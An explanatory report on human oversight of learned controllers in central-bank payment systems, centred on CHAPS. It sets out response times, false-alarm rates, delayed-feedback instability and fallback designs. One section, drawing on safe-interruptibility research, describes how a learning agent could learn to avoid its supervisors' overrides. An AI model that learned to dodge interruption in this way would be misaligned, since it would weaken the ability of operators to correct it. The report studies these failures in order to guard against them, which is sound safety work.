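# Human oversight and manual adjustment of self-adjusting payment systems

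## Payment systems and the settings that operators can change

Large payments between banks usually go through a computer system that a central bank runs. The system settles payments automatically, under rules that people wrote in advance. Researchers are testing software that learns from data and could manage the money in these systems, or change their settings, without waiting for an instruction. Human oversight of such software means watching what it does and correcting it when it misjudges conditions. Whether people can do that in time depends first on how payments settle and which settings can change during the day.

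### How a payment settles

Systems for large payments usually use real-time gross settlement (RTGS). "Gross" means the system settles each payment individually and in full, instead of adding up the day's payments and settling the difference. "Real-time" means it does so immediately. Each bank that takes part directly is called a participant and has an account at the central bank. When Bank A pays Bank B £10 million, the system checks that A has £10 million, subtracts it from A's account and adds it to B's. The payment then has finality, which means the system cannot undo it. If A paid by mistake, only a new payment from B can return the money.

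Most of the detail here comes from CHAPS, Britain's system for large payments, because its operator, the Bank of England, publishes the rules. CHAPS carries about 0.5% of British payments by number and 93% by value (Bank of England, 2018). In 2020 it typically carried £325 billion to £475 billion a day. The operator is the institution that runs the system, along with its staff on duty. A separate department of the Bank supervises CHAPS under the terms of the Bank's *CHAPS Reference Manual* (2025). This department, the overseer, checks whether the operator runs the system safely.

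### Why liquidity costs money, and how gridlock starts

Gross settlement removes the risk that a bank will fail while it still owes others for the day's payments, but the sending bank must have the full amount in its account at the moment of payment. A bank's intraday liquidity is the money it has available for these payments during the day. Some of it comes from payments the bank has just received from other banks. The bank provides the rest itself, from its balance at the central bank and by borrowing there for a few hours against collateral (securities pledged to secure the loan).

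How much of its own money a bank needs depends on timing. Let S(t) be everything the bank has sent by time t, and R(t) everything it has received. Its requirement for the day is the largest gap between the two:

$$L = \max_t \,[S(t) - R(t)]$$

A bank that sends £50 million before it receives anything needs £50 million available up front, even if £50 million arrives ten minutes later. Collateral that covers those ten minutes cannot earn a return elsewhere. Regulation has added to this cost. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, British banks could use the same liquid assets both as an emergency buffer and to fund payments. New rules ended this "double duty", as the Bank of England's *How has the Liquidity Saving Mechanism reduced banks' intraday liquidity costs* (2014) explains.

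Each bank can save money by waiting for incoming payments before it makes its own. But if all banks wait, payments bunch towards the end of the day, when a computer failure would leave more of them unsettled. In extreme cases this causes gridlock, in which every bank has payments to make but none can or will go first.

Suppose bank A owes bank B £100 million, B owes bank C £90 million and C owes A £80 million, and all three have small balances.

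| Bank | Balance before (£m) | Must pay (£m) | Is due to receive (£m) | Balance after joint settlement (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100, to B | 80, from C | 0 |
| B | 10 | 90, to C | 100, from A | 20 |
| C | 10 | 80, to A | 90, from B | 20 |

The payments can't settle one at a time, because the first bank to pay would need between £80 million and £100 million, and no bank has more than £20 million. If all three payments settle at the same instant, the banks can exchange £270 million while drawing on only Bank A's £20 million.

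### How the matching works

A liquidity-saving mechanism holds payments in a queue, finds ones that offset each other, and settles them together. CHAPS has had one since April 2013, and the Bank of England's *Liquidity Saving Mechanism User Guide* (2021) sets out the steps. A bank marks each payment urgent or non-urgent. Urgent payments settle immediately if the bank has enough money and its own limits allow it, while non-urgent payments wait in the queue. Every two minutes, the system pauses urgent settlement for about 20 seconds and runs a matching algorithm on up to 500 queued payments from each bank.

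The algorithm first calculates the balance each account would have if all these payments settled. If any account would fall below zero, the algorithm removes payments from the bottom of the sorted list until no account would be overdrawn. The remaining payments settle simultaneously, subject to each bank's limits. Runs alternate between searching for chains across all banks and searching only for pairs. The three payments above form a chain in which no two banks owe each other, so a run on pairs would leave them in the queue for the next run.

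If B's computers fail and B can't send its payment, C would have to pay £80 million with only £10 million, so the algorithm drops C's payment. A needed that money, so it falls short too. No payments settle, not even the one from C to A, which doesn't involve B.

The Bank of England estimates that the mechanism cut the banks' combined need for intraday liquidity by about £4 billion, or 20%, in its first year, while payments waited seven and a half minutes on average. The estimate is inexact because it compares actual use with a statistical projection of what banks would otherwise have needed. Simulations before the launch had predicted a reduction of around 30%. The shortfall probably came from assumptions about how banks would behave and from the arrival of new participants, and it is a reason for caution about simulations of payment systems in general.

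The two-minute gap is itself a compromise. It keeps the system free for urgent payments about 85% of the time, and it lets non-urgent payments build up so that each run has more to match. A longer gap would improve the odds of a match and make everyone wait longer. A shorter one would do the reverse. (The guide also mentions about 600 runs a day, which cannot be right for a two-minute gap: a twelve-hour day has room for 360 at most.)

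### Who may change what

Here, a setting is any number or rule that someone can change while the system is in service. The CHAPS documents are fairly clear about who can change which settings. The user guide covers the banks' own controls, the reference manual covers closing times and targets, and the Bank of England's *Extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026) covers the opening time.

| Setting in CHAPS | Who may change it | When, or how often |
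|---|---|---|
| Priority of a queued payment | The bank that sent it | At any time while it waits |
| Limit on net payments to one bank, or to all | Each participant | During the day, by hand or by switching to a stored profile |
| Block on all payments to one bank (a "bilateral brake") | Each participant | At any time during the day |
| Share of the balance kept for urgent payments | Each participant | At any time |
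| Amount of intraday credit | Each participant, against collateral | Not before 08:00 |
| Which collateral counts | Bank of England | When it reviews its policy |
| Closing time | Bank of England, at a bank's request or on its own initiative | Case by case, up to 20:00 |
| Targets for how early banks must pay | Bank of England alone | At its discretion |
| Fees | Bank of England | Yearly |
| Opening time | Bank of England, after consultation | Rarely |
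| Gap between matching runs | Bank of England, as designer of the mechanism | Two minutes in both 2014 and 2021 |

Participants control nearly all the settings that change within minutes, while the operator's settings change over months or years. For example, the Bank of England consulted in July 2025 on opening CHAPS earlier, heard from 42 organisations, and decided in February 2026 to move the start from 06:00 to 01:30. It aims to make the change in September 2027. Payment targets also change slowly, although the Bank reserves the right to adjust them without anyone's agreement. In 2014, banks had to settle 50% of their day's value by noon and 85% by 15:00. The 2025 manual requires larger and systemically important banks to reach 50% by noon, 75% by 15:00 and 90% by 17:00.

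The closing time is the exception, a core setting that the Bank of England can change at short notice on a person's judgement, with participants' staff in contact by telephone. A bank that cannot send its payments may ask for an extension until 17:30, or until 17:50 if only payments between financial institutions remain. The Bank of England must not refuse unreasonably and must normally give a reason if it refuses. It can also extend the day without a request, for instance when a bank has tried and failed to fix a fault, or when nobody there answers the telephone.

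The gap between matching runs is among the settings that change least often. The user guide does not list it among the controls open to participants, and changes to the system's design go through testing and discussion with users. The gap may have changed since 2021. The Bank of England moved to a new system in April 2025, according to its *RTGS and CHAPS Annual Report 2024/25*, and *Functionality of the new RTGS service* describes the Bank's plans for a better matching algorithm in that system. Still, software that adjusted the gap every few minutes would turn a setting that people have changed through projects into one that changes during the day.

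Other countries set fees and operating hours differently. The Swiss system charges less for payments that banks send early, which makes the fee a tool for managing liquidity. Payment Expert's *Bank of England's renewed RTGS posts strong first months* (2025) lists the Swiss, Indian and Mexican systems as open around the clock, and America's Fedwire as open for about 22 hours each business day. Longer hours affect oversight because someone has to be available throughout them. Under the Bank of England's planned "alert and respond" arrangement for the new early session in CHAPS, automatic monitoring will call out senior staff for critical incidents, while lesser problems will wait until 06:00. A setting that had drifted to an unhelpful but permitted value would probably count as a lesser problem.

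### Fixed rules, formulas and learned controllers

An automatic system can choose a setting, such as the time between matching runs, in three ways, and the differences matter to the people who supervise the system.

A fixed rule keeps the same value all day, such as 120 seconds, but fixed rules can still cause problems in combination. CHAPS lets a bank direct all incoming money to the part of its account reserved for urgent payments. If the bank does this while the other part is at zero, none of its non-urgent payments settle. The Bank of England calls this "headroom headlock".

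A rule can also adapt by a written formula. An invented one would lengthen the gap when business is slow:

$$\text{gap} = 120 \text{ seconds} \times \frac{\text{normal arrivals}}{\text{current arrivals}}$$

with a floor of 60 seconds and a ceiling of 600. If arrivals fall by a fifth, the gap becomes 150 seconds. Anyone on duty can check that with a calculator, and can work out in advance what the rule will do on a bank holiday.

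A learned controller is software whose rule comes from data or trial and error rather than being written by a person. It might take in the time of day, the length of the queue and the pace of arrivals, and return a gap of 240 seconds. Staff can see that number, but to find out what the controller would do in other conditions, they have to run it on those conditions, and they may not think of the ones that matter. The particular danger is distribution shift, a change that makes conditions unlike those from which the software learned. A formula can misjudge such conditions just as badly, but its reader can see beforehand that it responds only to arrivals.

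Whose software it is matters equally. A participant's software controls when its own bank pays and how much liquidity the bank sets aside. If it goes wrong, the bank's staff can switch it off, and the damage starts with that bank, although others may then wait for its payments. The operator's software affects all participants at once, and they cannot switch it off. CHAPS rules forbid banks from holding payments back in their own scheduling programs, except in emergencies, so a bank manages its queue through controls inside the system that the central bank operates. A bank's learned software would therefore work by changing limits and priorities there, within whatever range the central bank permits.

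### Five levels of autonomy

The most direct proposal for learned software in this field concerns the participant's side. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, consider a bank's cash manager, the person who decides how much liquidity to provide and which payments to send first. They sort AI systems that could help into five levels:

1. As a tool, the software raises simple alerts and answers questions about balances. The cash manager makes every decision.
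2. As an assistant, it recommends actions, such as a transfer of liquidity, and the cash manager carries them out.
3. As an operator, it runs predefined routines by itself, such as sending non-urgent payments under set rules.
4. As an actor, it changes payment priorities or liquidity strategy as conditions change, within risk limits that the cash manager sets.
5. As an agent, it runs the whole process from end to end with minimal oversight.

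The third label is unrelated to the institution that operates a payment system. In this report, "operator" means that institution and its staff, except in references to Level 3.

Two standard terms from the study of automation apply to this scale. The first two levels have a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each action before it takes effect. From Level 3, there is a human on the loop, meaning the software acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. By Level 5, the person watches so little that the term overstates the oversight. A person usually steps in with an override, replacing the software's decision or setting with another. They can also switch to a fallback mode, a simpler way of running with fixed rules or by hand, or use a kill switch, which immediately stops an automated system or its access to a market or network.

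The scale measures how much the software may do without human approval, not how many institutions are affected, so it fits the operator's side less well. A controller that sets the time between matching runs, within bounds fixed by staff, would count as Level 4, and so would a program that reorders one bank's queue. But an error in the controller affects every bank in the country's main payment system.

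### What is in use

Rule-based automation is used throughout these systems. The matching algorithm is one example, and Aldasoro and Desai note that banks already use predefined rules for simple decisions on small or non-urgent payments. Learned software is much less established. Their experiments, mostly at Level 2, gave invented scenarios to OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose language model, and involved no real payments. The model's answers were cautious and largely consistent. In the journal version (Aldasoro and Desai, 2026), published in July 2026, they still ask how far such models can assist with high-level tasks.

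No central bank is publicly known to let a learned controller change core settlement settings. This conclusion rests on a limited search of news and research papers, and a central bank could run a trial without announcing it. But the published rules for CHAPS support the conclusion, because they leave closing times to the Bank of England's judgement and require lengthy testing of design changes.

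In a policy brief on the same work, Aldasoro and Desai recommend keeping people firmly in the loop and starting with low-risk tasks, such as non-urgent queues. They also want simulations with several interacting AI systems before any system-wide use. The advice seems sound for a single bank's queue, but the operator's matching runs act on the non-urgent queues of all banks together, and a task that is low-risk for one bank may not be low-risk across all of them.

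### An invented case: the misread lull

No real case exists, so this example uses an invented system much like CHAPS. It settles £360 billion over a twelve-hour day, or £30 billion an hour, and its participants together use about £20 billion of intraday liquidity. A learned controller sets the gap between matching runs, which is normally two minutes but can be anything from one to ten. Its inputs are the time of day and the system-wide totals of payments arriving and payments waiting. It learned from two years of records in which arrivals often dropped by a fifth, at lunchtime or on foreign holidays. On those occasions, a longer gap produced more matches and did little harm. The records contain no long failure at a large bank.

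At 11:00 the payment computers of Bank L fail. Bank L normally sends and receives a fifth of all payments by value. It can no longer send payments, but its account at the central bank is open and still receives money. Across the system, arrivals in the queue fall by a fifth. This matches the pattern of an ordinary lull, so the controller lengthens the gap to four minutes at 11:04 and to eight at 11:12. The written formula above would not have lengthened it beyond two and a half minutes.

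A payment that enters the queue at a random moment waits on average half the gap between runs, so the average wait for a first attempt at matching now rises from one minute to four. Meanwhile, Bank L receives up to £1.5 billion every 15 minutes and pays out none of it. The true figure would be lower, because some payments to Bank L can settle only against payments from it, but the other banks still run short of money. Some begin to hold back payments until they receive money, so payment arrivals fall again and the controller's inputs look even more like a lull.

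A person whose screen showed Bank L's payments and balance could tell this apart from a real lull. In a real lull, a bank's sending and receiving slow down together, but Bank L's outgoing payments have dropped to zero and its balance is climbing. The controller still appears to be working properly, because every gap it has chosen is within its permitted range and the matching runs work as designed.

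Under the CHAPS rules, a bank in Bank L's position must tell the operator within 15 minutes of becoming aware of the problem. If its staff notice at once and take the full 15 minutes, the call comes at 11:15, after both changes. The duty staff could then set the gap back to two minutes, or switch the controller off and use the fixed rule instead. The other banks could apply their brakes and stop paying Bank L. Resetting the gap is quick, but it doesn't free the money already in Bank L's account. Those payments are final, and the other banks cannot use the money until Bank L can send payments again.

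## Theory of how quickly an operator can detect and correct a fault

In the invented case, staff could reset the interval between matching runs almost instantly, but first they had to learn that something was wrong, find the cause and get permission to act. Engineers have studied such delays for decades, mostly in machines, and have derived mathematical limits on what a late correction can achieve. These limits rest on assumptions that suit an aircraft better than a group of banks, so each assumption needs checking before the limits are applied to a payment system.

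### Response time and time until harm

The time an operator needs to correct a fault has four parts:

$$T_{\text{response}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{diagnose}} + T_{\text{authorise}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until an alarm sounds or somebody notices. Diagnosis is the search for the cause. Authorisation ends when someone with the power to change the setting agrees to the change. Action covers the change and any wait until it takes effect. The correction comes in time only if these four stages together take less than $T_{\text{harm}}$, the time from the start of the fault until the damage the operator wants to avoid.

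Suppose Bank L fails at 11:00, in a busy hour when the invented system settles £1 billion a minute, twice its average. All the figures here are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Bank L's call reaches the operator after 15 minutes. Staff take 10 minutes to connect the longer gap with Bank L's failure, and a senior manager takes 5 minutes to approve an override. Staff then take 2 minutes to reset the gap, start a run by hand and get the other banks to block payments to Bank L. The response is complete at 11:32, 32 minutes after the failure.

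By 11:32, £2.8 billion of payments are late, because the controller has wrongly delayed a tenth of all payments by value, or £100 million a minute, since it first lengthened the gap at 11:04. Bank L, which normally receives a fifth of all payments, has meanwhile taken in up to £200 million a minute and paid out nothing, so it may hold £6.4 billion of other banks' money. If those banks can lose £5 billion before they start to hold back their own payments, $T_{\text{harm}}$ is 25 minutes and the staff are 7 minutes late.

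| Part of the response | As the case stands (minutes) | With an alarm on each bank's outgoing payments, and authority given in advance (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | 10 | 10 |
| Authorisation | 5 | 0 |
| Action | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 15 |

A better control panel could save 2 minutes at most. An alarm that monitors the right figures would save much more time, as would deciding in advance who may override the controller without asking. The 10 minutes for diagnosis is a guess, and experiments on human supervisors can estimate it better than theory can.

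### Why nobody can reverse the damage

Once staff reset the gap, most of the £2.8 billion settles within a run or two, which ends the harm unless a payment has already missed a deadline. The reset does not recover the £6.4 billion, because those payments are final and Bank L cannot yet send the money back.

Letting the operator undo settled payments would do more harm than the fault itself. Suppose Bank C receives £80 million at 11:05 and uses it to pay Bank D, which then pays Bank E. If the operator could cancel the first payment at 11:30, C might be unable to cover what it had sent to D, and D's payment to E would also be in doubt. Every bank would have to treat incoming money as provisional for as long as a reversal was possible, which would bring back the risk between banks that gross settlement is meant to remove.

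Two economists in the Federal Reserve System have put both kinds of damage into one model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider AI systems that take actions in finance, such as a trading agent whose borrowing has to stay below a limit. The paper is preliminary and gives their own views. The agent's level of risk normally fluctuates around a safe value. A hidden fault then adds a steady drift towards the limit, while monitors take noisy readings at regular intervals. If the safe value lies a distance $g_0$ from the limit and the drift covers $\nu$ per unit of time, the agent reaches the limit after about

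$$T_{\text{esc}} = \frac{g_0}{\nu}$$

Oversight works if detection plus reaction takes less time than this. In their formula, the expected time to detect the fault is

$$E[D] = \Delta\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathcal{D}}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the interval between readings, $\alpha$ is the tolerated level of false alarms, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much evidence of the fault one reading contains. In their trading example, readings come every 0.1 seconds, $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $\mathcal{D}$ is 0.2, so detection takes 3.5 seconds. The reaction adds 0.05 seconds, and the agent would need 20 seconds to reach its limit. With a reading every 30 seconds, the same formula gives a detection time of more than 17 minutes, and oversight is useless.

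Even a response that beats $T_{\text{esc}}$ can fail, because random movements may carry the agent over the limit early. For a total delay $w$ and random movements of size $s$, the probability of crossing the limit before the correction is

$$q(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\nu w - g_0}{s\sqrt{w}}\right) + e^{2\nu g_0/s^2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\nu w - g_0}{s\sqrt{w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The invented case fits this form if $g_0$ is the £5 billion that the other banks can afford to lose and $\nu$ is £0.2 billion a minute. Assume that their liquidity also swings at random, typically by £0.5 billion in one minute and by about £1.9 billion in fifteen. The 32-minute response then fails with a probability of 77%. The 15-minute response fails with a probability of 20%, although it finishes ten minutes inside the deadline.

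Nagaraj and Lee bound the total risk over a period $T$ by adding three terms. One is the small chance that ordinary fluctuations cross the limit without any fault. The middle term is the chance of a fault multiplied by $q$. The last is the chance of an irreversible event, such as a payment that has gone out:

$$P(\text{irreversible event}) = 1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the rate at which such events occur. At one event per 1,000 days, the probability of at least one in a 250-day year is 22%, and adding monitors does not change this. The paper acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from its assumption that the events are instantaneous and that their rate depends only on which actions the software can take. A monitor can therefore detect an event only after it has happened, and the remedy is to remove the action from the software's reach beforehand.

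The assumption fails if there is a delay between the start of an action and the point at which it becomes irreversible. Staff can then step in, provided they respond within that delay. Nagaraj and Lee therefore count a compulsory settlement delay as prevention. Payments in a CHAPS-style queue have such a delay, but if matching runs every two minutes, the average wait for a first attempt is only one minute. A 15-minute hold would give staff a realistic chance to step in, but the banks would lose much of the speed and liquidity that the system provides.

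How closely the result applies also depends on what the software does. Each payment that a bank's agent releases is irreversible. The invented controller only changes a gap, which staff can change back, and only the payments that banks chose to send are irreversible. The relevant half of the model for that controller is therefore the one about whether staff can act in time.

Several other assumptions make the supervisor's task easier. The model assumes that the correction stops the drift completely and at once, that the fault lasts longer than detection takes, and that the fault changes the drift but not the size of the random movements. It also assumes that the drift is constant. In a payment system, the drift would probably accelerate once banks began to hold back payments, so $T_{\text{esc}}$ would overstate the time available. The paper's simulations closely match most of its formulas,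 but they share the same assumptions, so they confirm only the algebra. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative and leave estimating real ones to others.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

The obvious way to shorten detection is to check more often and to set off the alarm at weaker signs of trouble. Both increase the number of false alarms. Suppose an automatic monitor makes 600 checks a day on 250 working days, which is 150,000 checks a year. It raises a false alarm in 0.5% of them. One real fault occurs each year, and the monitor catches it with a probability of 90%. The expected numbers are

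$$150{,}000 \times 0.005 = 750 \text{ false alarms}, \qquad 1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \text{ real ones}$$

so the share of alarms that are real is 0.9 / 750.9, or about 0.12%. Staff receive three alarms a day and meet a real one about every thirteen months. Somebody who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99.8% of the time.

| Change to the monitor | False alarms a year | Real faults caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
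|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 0.90 | 0.12% |
| Catches 99% of faults | 750 | 0.99 | 0.13% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.05% | 75 | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| 60 checks a day | 75 | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.05% and 60 checks a day | 7.5 | 0.90 | 11% |
| Alarm only after two positive checks in a row | 3.75 | 0.81 | 18% |

The share of alarms that are real is low because faults are rare, so a monitor that catches more faults barely raises it. At 600 checks a day, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about six in a million for half of all alarms to be real.

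Running fewer checks helps as much as lowering the error rate, but it delays detection. Cutting from 600 checks to 60 over a twelve-hour day widens the interval between checks from 72 seconds to 12 minutes. The average wait for the next check then rises from 36 seconds to 6 minutes, about a quarter of the 25 minutes available in the hypothetical case.

The last row of the table has the best figures, but they are the most doubtful because they depend on two checks in a row making independent errors. The cause of a false alarm, such as a foreign holiday, will usually still be present 72 seconds later. If half of all false alarms repeat at the next check, 375 false alarms a year remain and only 0.2% of alarms are real.

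The detection formula above shows how much longer detection takes when a monitor that accumulates evidence over many checks is set to raise fewer false alarms. We treat $\alpha$ as the false-alarm rate per check. With a check every 72 seconds and clear evidence ($\mathcal{D} = 1$), detection takes about 7 minutes at a rate of 0.5% and just under 10 minutes at 0.05%. Cutting false alarms tenfold is worth this delay of less than 3 minutes. With weak evidence ($\mathcal{D} = 0.2$), the same cut lengthens detection from 32 minutes to 46, and both are too slow.

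Extra monitors are a natural response, and they disappoint if they all read the same data. Nagaraj and Lee give the error variance of $N$ averaged monitors as

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one monitor's error and $r$ is the correlation between any two monitors' errors. If $r$ is 0.8, five monitors reduce the variance by 16%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 20%. Some faults leave no trace at all in the data that the monitors collect, and then no number of monitors detects them. The misread lull comes close to this for monitors that see only system-wide totals, and a single monitor of each bank's outgoing payments would help more than any number of them.

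### How late correction can make an error grow

So far the only drawback of a slow response has been the damage that builds up in the meantime. Repeated corrections based on old information can also make the error itself larger. Let $x$ be an error, such as a bank's shortage of liquidity. Its cash manager corrects it continuously but sees figures that are $d$ minutes old:

$$x'(t) = -K\,x(t-d)$$

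$K$ is the share of the observed error that the cash manager removes per minute. To find the limit of stability, look for a steady oscillation, $x = e^{i\omega t}$. Substituting it gives $i\omega = -K e^{-i\omega d}$, which first holds when $\omega d = \pi/2$ and $\omega = K$. The correction is therefore stable only if

$$K d < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.571$$

With a delay of ten minutes, $K$ must stay below about 0.157 per minute. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) describes how an error that was constant beforehand changes depending on $Kd$. If $Kd$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and 1.571, it alternates between shortage and surplus in swings that shrink over time, and above 1.571 the swings grow without limit.

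Suppose a bank has been £100 million short for some time, and its cash manager starts to correct the shortage using figures that are ten minutes old. Negative numbers are surpluses.

| Minutes since the first correction | Shortage with K = 0.03 (£m) | Shortage with K = 0.1 (£m) | Shortage with K = 0.3 (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 70 | 0 | −200 |
| 20 | 45 | −50 | −50 |
| 30 | 28 | −17 | 550 |
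| 40 | 17 | 21 | −313 |

In the last column, the cash manager makes sensible decisions based on figures that are ten minutes old. The screen shows a shortage of £100 million for the whole of the first ten minutes, so the cash manager adds £30 million a minute, for a total of £300 million, three times what the bank needed. When the surplus appears on the screen, the cash manager withdraws too much, and after half an hour the shortage is more than five times its original size.

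Real delays vary. One person may act on figures five minutes old and another on figures fifteen minutes old. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a loop with such a mixture of delays is stable whenever it would be stable with a single fixed delay of the same average length. A ten-minute average therefore still allows any $K$ below 0.157. The proof assumes that the mixture stays fixed, so it does not guarantee stability if delays lengthen overall in a crisis.

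The equation leaves out any tendency of the error to disappear by itself. Payment systems have some natural recovery, because a bank that is short at 11:00 often receives money at 11:10. If this recovery is stronger than the manual correction, a delay cannot cause instability. In gridlock the recovery stops, so the equation describes the system fairly well just when staff are most tempted to make large corrections.

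An operator's safest override is to set a known value once and leave it. Setting the gap back to two minutes, for example, involves no repeated response to old figures, so the stability limit does not apply. The system can become unstable when staff repeatedly adjust the setting while the controller is also adjusting it. If both react to the same ten-minute-old error, each with a $K$ of 0.1, the combined value of 0.2 exceeds the limit, although either would be stable alone. Staff who want to make repeated adjustments by hand should switch the controller off first.

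### What overrides do to software that is still learning

A controller that keeps learning while it runs also learns from the periods when staff override it. Much of this software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favors the actions with higher rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed how overrides can distort this process. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. The robot learns to favor sorting, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes and nobody intended the interventions to train it.

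Whether this happens depends on how the program updates its estimates. Let $Q(s,a)$ be its estimate of the total future reward from action $a$ in situation $s$. Q-learning, a standard method, updates the estimate after each step by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\eta$ is the speed of learning, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum assumes that the program will take the best available action next, whatever it really does. This is off-policy learning, because the program estimates the value of one way of behaving while it follows another. Sarsa, a closely related method, replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that actually comes next. That is on-policy learning. If staff forced the next action, Sarsa includes its consequences in the estimate.

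Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a very small example that is easy to adapt to matching runs. Suppose the controller earns 0.9 points for each step at the normal gap and 1 point for each step at a long gap, with each later step counting half as much as the one before. Without overrides, a long gap is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the normal gap is worth 1.8. Now suppose staff cancel at least half of the long gaps at the following step, so that the controller earns nothing for that step. Counting the overrides, a long gap is worth at most 1.75, so an on-policy learner switches to the normal gap. An off-policy learner still values the long gap at 2 and chooses it whenever staff leave it alone.

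Orseau and Armstrong call a program safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning already has this property, and Sarsa gains it with a small change that makes its updates during an override use an action the program would have picked itself. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust behaviour directly, instead of estimating values, can also be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for learning software, groups one such method, policy gradient, with Sarsa as unsafe in its standard form but sometimes easy to fix.

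Safe interruptibility prevents a payment system's controller from learning to avoid its supervisors, for example by stopping just short of the gap at which they usually step in, but it also prevents the controller from learning that they were right to intervene. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so an override contains no information about the task. In the misread lull, however, the override contains a lot of information that an off-policy controller would not learn from. It would treat the next bank failure as a lull again unless someone changed its reward or gave it data about Bank L.

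The proof also has conditions that a live payment system could hardly meet. The program must be able to reach every situation from every other and must try every action in each one infinitely often, including ten-minute gaps during a crisis. Overrides must also fail some of the time, or the program may never explore enough. In one version of the proof, an override works with a probability of up to $1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the program has been in that situation and $c$ is a constant no greater than 1. With $c = 1$, an override on the hundredth occasion would have at least a one-in-ten chance of failing. An operator would surely insist on overrides that always work and accept losing the mathematical guarantee.

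### Preset bounds and limits on speed

If people cannot respond faster, designers can slow the damage. The simplest way is to put bounds on a setting, as blockchain lending systems already do. In the invented case, a ceiling of three minutes instead of ten would limit the average wait for a first matching attempt to a minute and a half, whatever the controller had learned. Bounds work even when no operator is available to detect or diagnose the fault. Nagaraj and Lee point to trading firms, which block oversized orders at the gateway because nobody can recall a completed trade.

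Bounds fail if they allow serious harm, as in the misread lull, where every gap was permitted. They also fail if they rule out the right response. *Coordinated Mean-Field Control for Systemic Risk* (Yamanaka, 2025) models a central bank that stabilises banks' liquidity with an interest rate and with supervision, each confined to a fixed range. In some simulations, the central bank lost control because its instruments had reached the ends of their ranges. These instruments are not payment system settings, but the difficulty is the same. Tighter bounds protect better against a bad controller but also restrict what a good one can do in an emergency.

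Limiting how fast a setting can change reduces $\nu$ and so lengthens $T_{\text{esc}}$. For example, if the gap may lengthen by only half a minute every ten minutes, the move from two minutes to eight takes two hours instead of twelve minutes. The limit does not affect events outside the controller, so Bank L would still take in £200 million a minute. It should apply only to moves away from a safe value, or it would also slow the return.

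Slower changes leave more time to respond but are harder to notice, and the formulas in Nagaraj and Lee's model imply that this can cancel the benefit. The time to reach the limit is inversely proportional to the drift, but the evidence in each reading depends on the square of the drift. If the drift halves, the time available doubles and the time to detection roughly quadruples. In their trading example, a drift at one eighth of the original speed would reach the limit after 160 seconds, while detection would take about 221. This applies to monitors that check each move separately. A second alarm on the level of the setting, triggered for instance whenever the gap passes four minutes, would catch these slow drifts with little extra effort.

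### Freezing the learning

A frozen controller keeps running but stops changing its rule. *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field* (Zhong, 2026) describes such a mode for software that screens bank customers. When a statistical index shows that incoming data have moved too far from their earlier pattern, the software stops adapting its threshold for sending cases to human reviewers and picks more of its confident decisions for checking. The paper does not separately test how well the freeze works, and screening allows far more time than settlement.

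Freezing a controller's rule prevents it from learning the wrong behavior from unusual conditions, but doesn't help when the existing rule is already wrong for those conditions. Freezing the invented controller's rule at 11:05 would not have stopped it from lengthening the gap to eight minutes at 11:12. A separate command freezes the setting, and it can do harm. If an operator gave that command at 11:13, it would hold the gap at eight minutes.

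Another option is to pause learning only while an override lasts, but this also has drawbacks. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that if the pause amounts to ending the trial, the program collects less reward in total. Orseau and Armstrong add that deleting the interrupted periods from the training data probably introduces a bias of its own. A payment controller trained that way would learn from few examples of the days when staff had to intervene.

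### A fallback controller

The most developed design, called the Simplex architecture, keeps a second, simpler controller ready. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. A checker accepts the fast program's output if the list is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The Boeing 777 applies the same idea, pairing elaborate new control software with a secondary controller derived from the well-understood 747. The new software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller could handle.

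In a payment system, the checker often cannot determine whether a command is correct, because nobody knows the ideal gap at any given moment. It can still test whether the fallback could handle the result. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it meets all safety limits, and as recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, can keep the system within those limits indefinitely. The system must switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for the fastest possible change before the next check.

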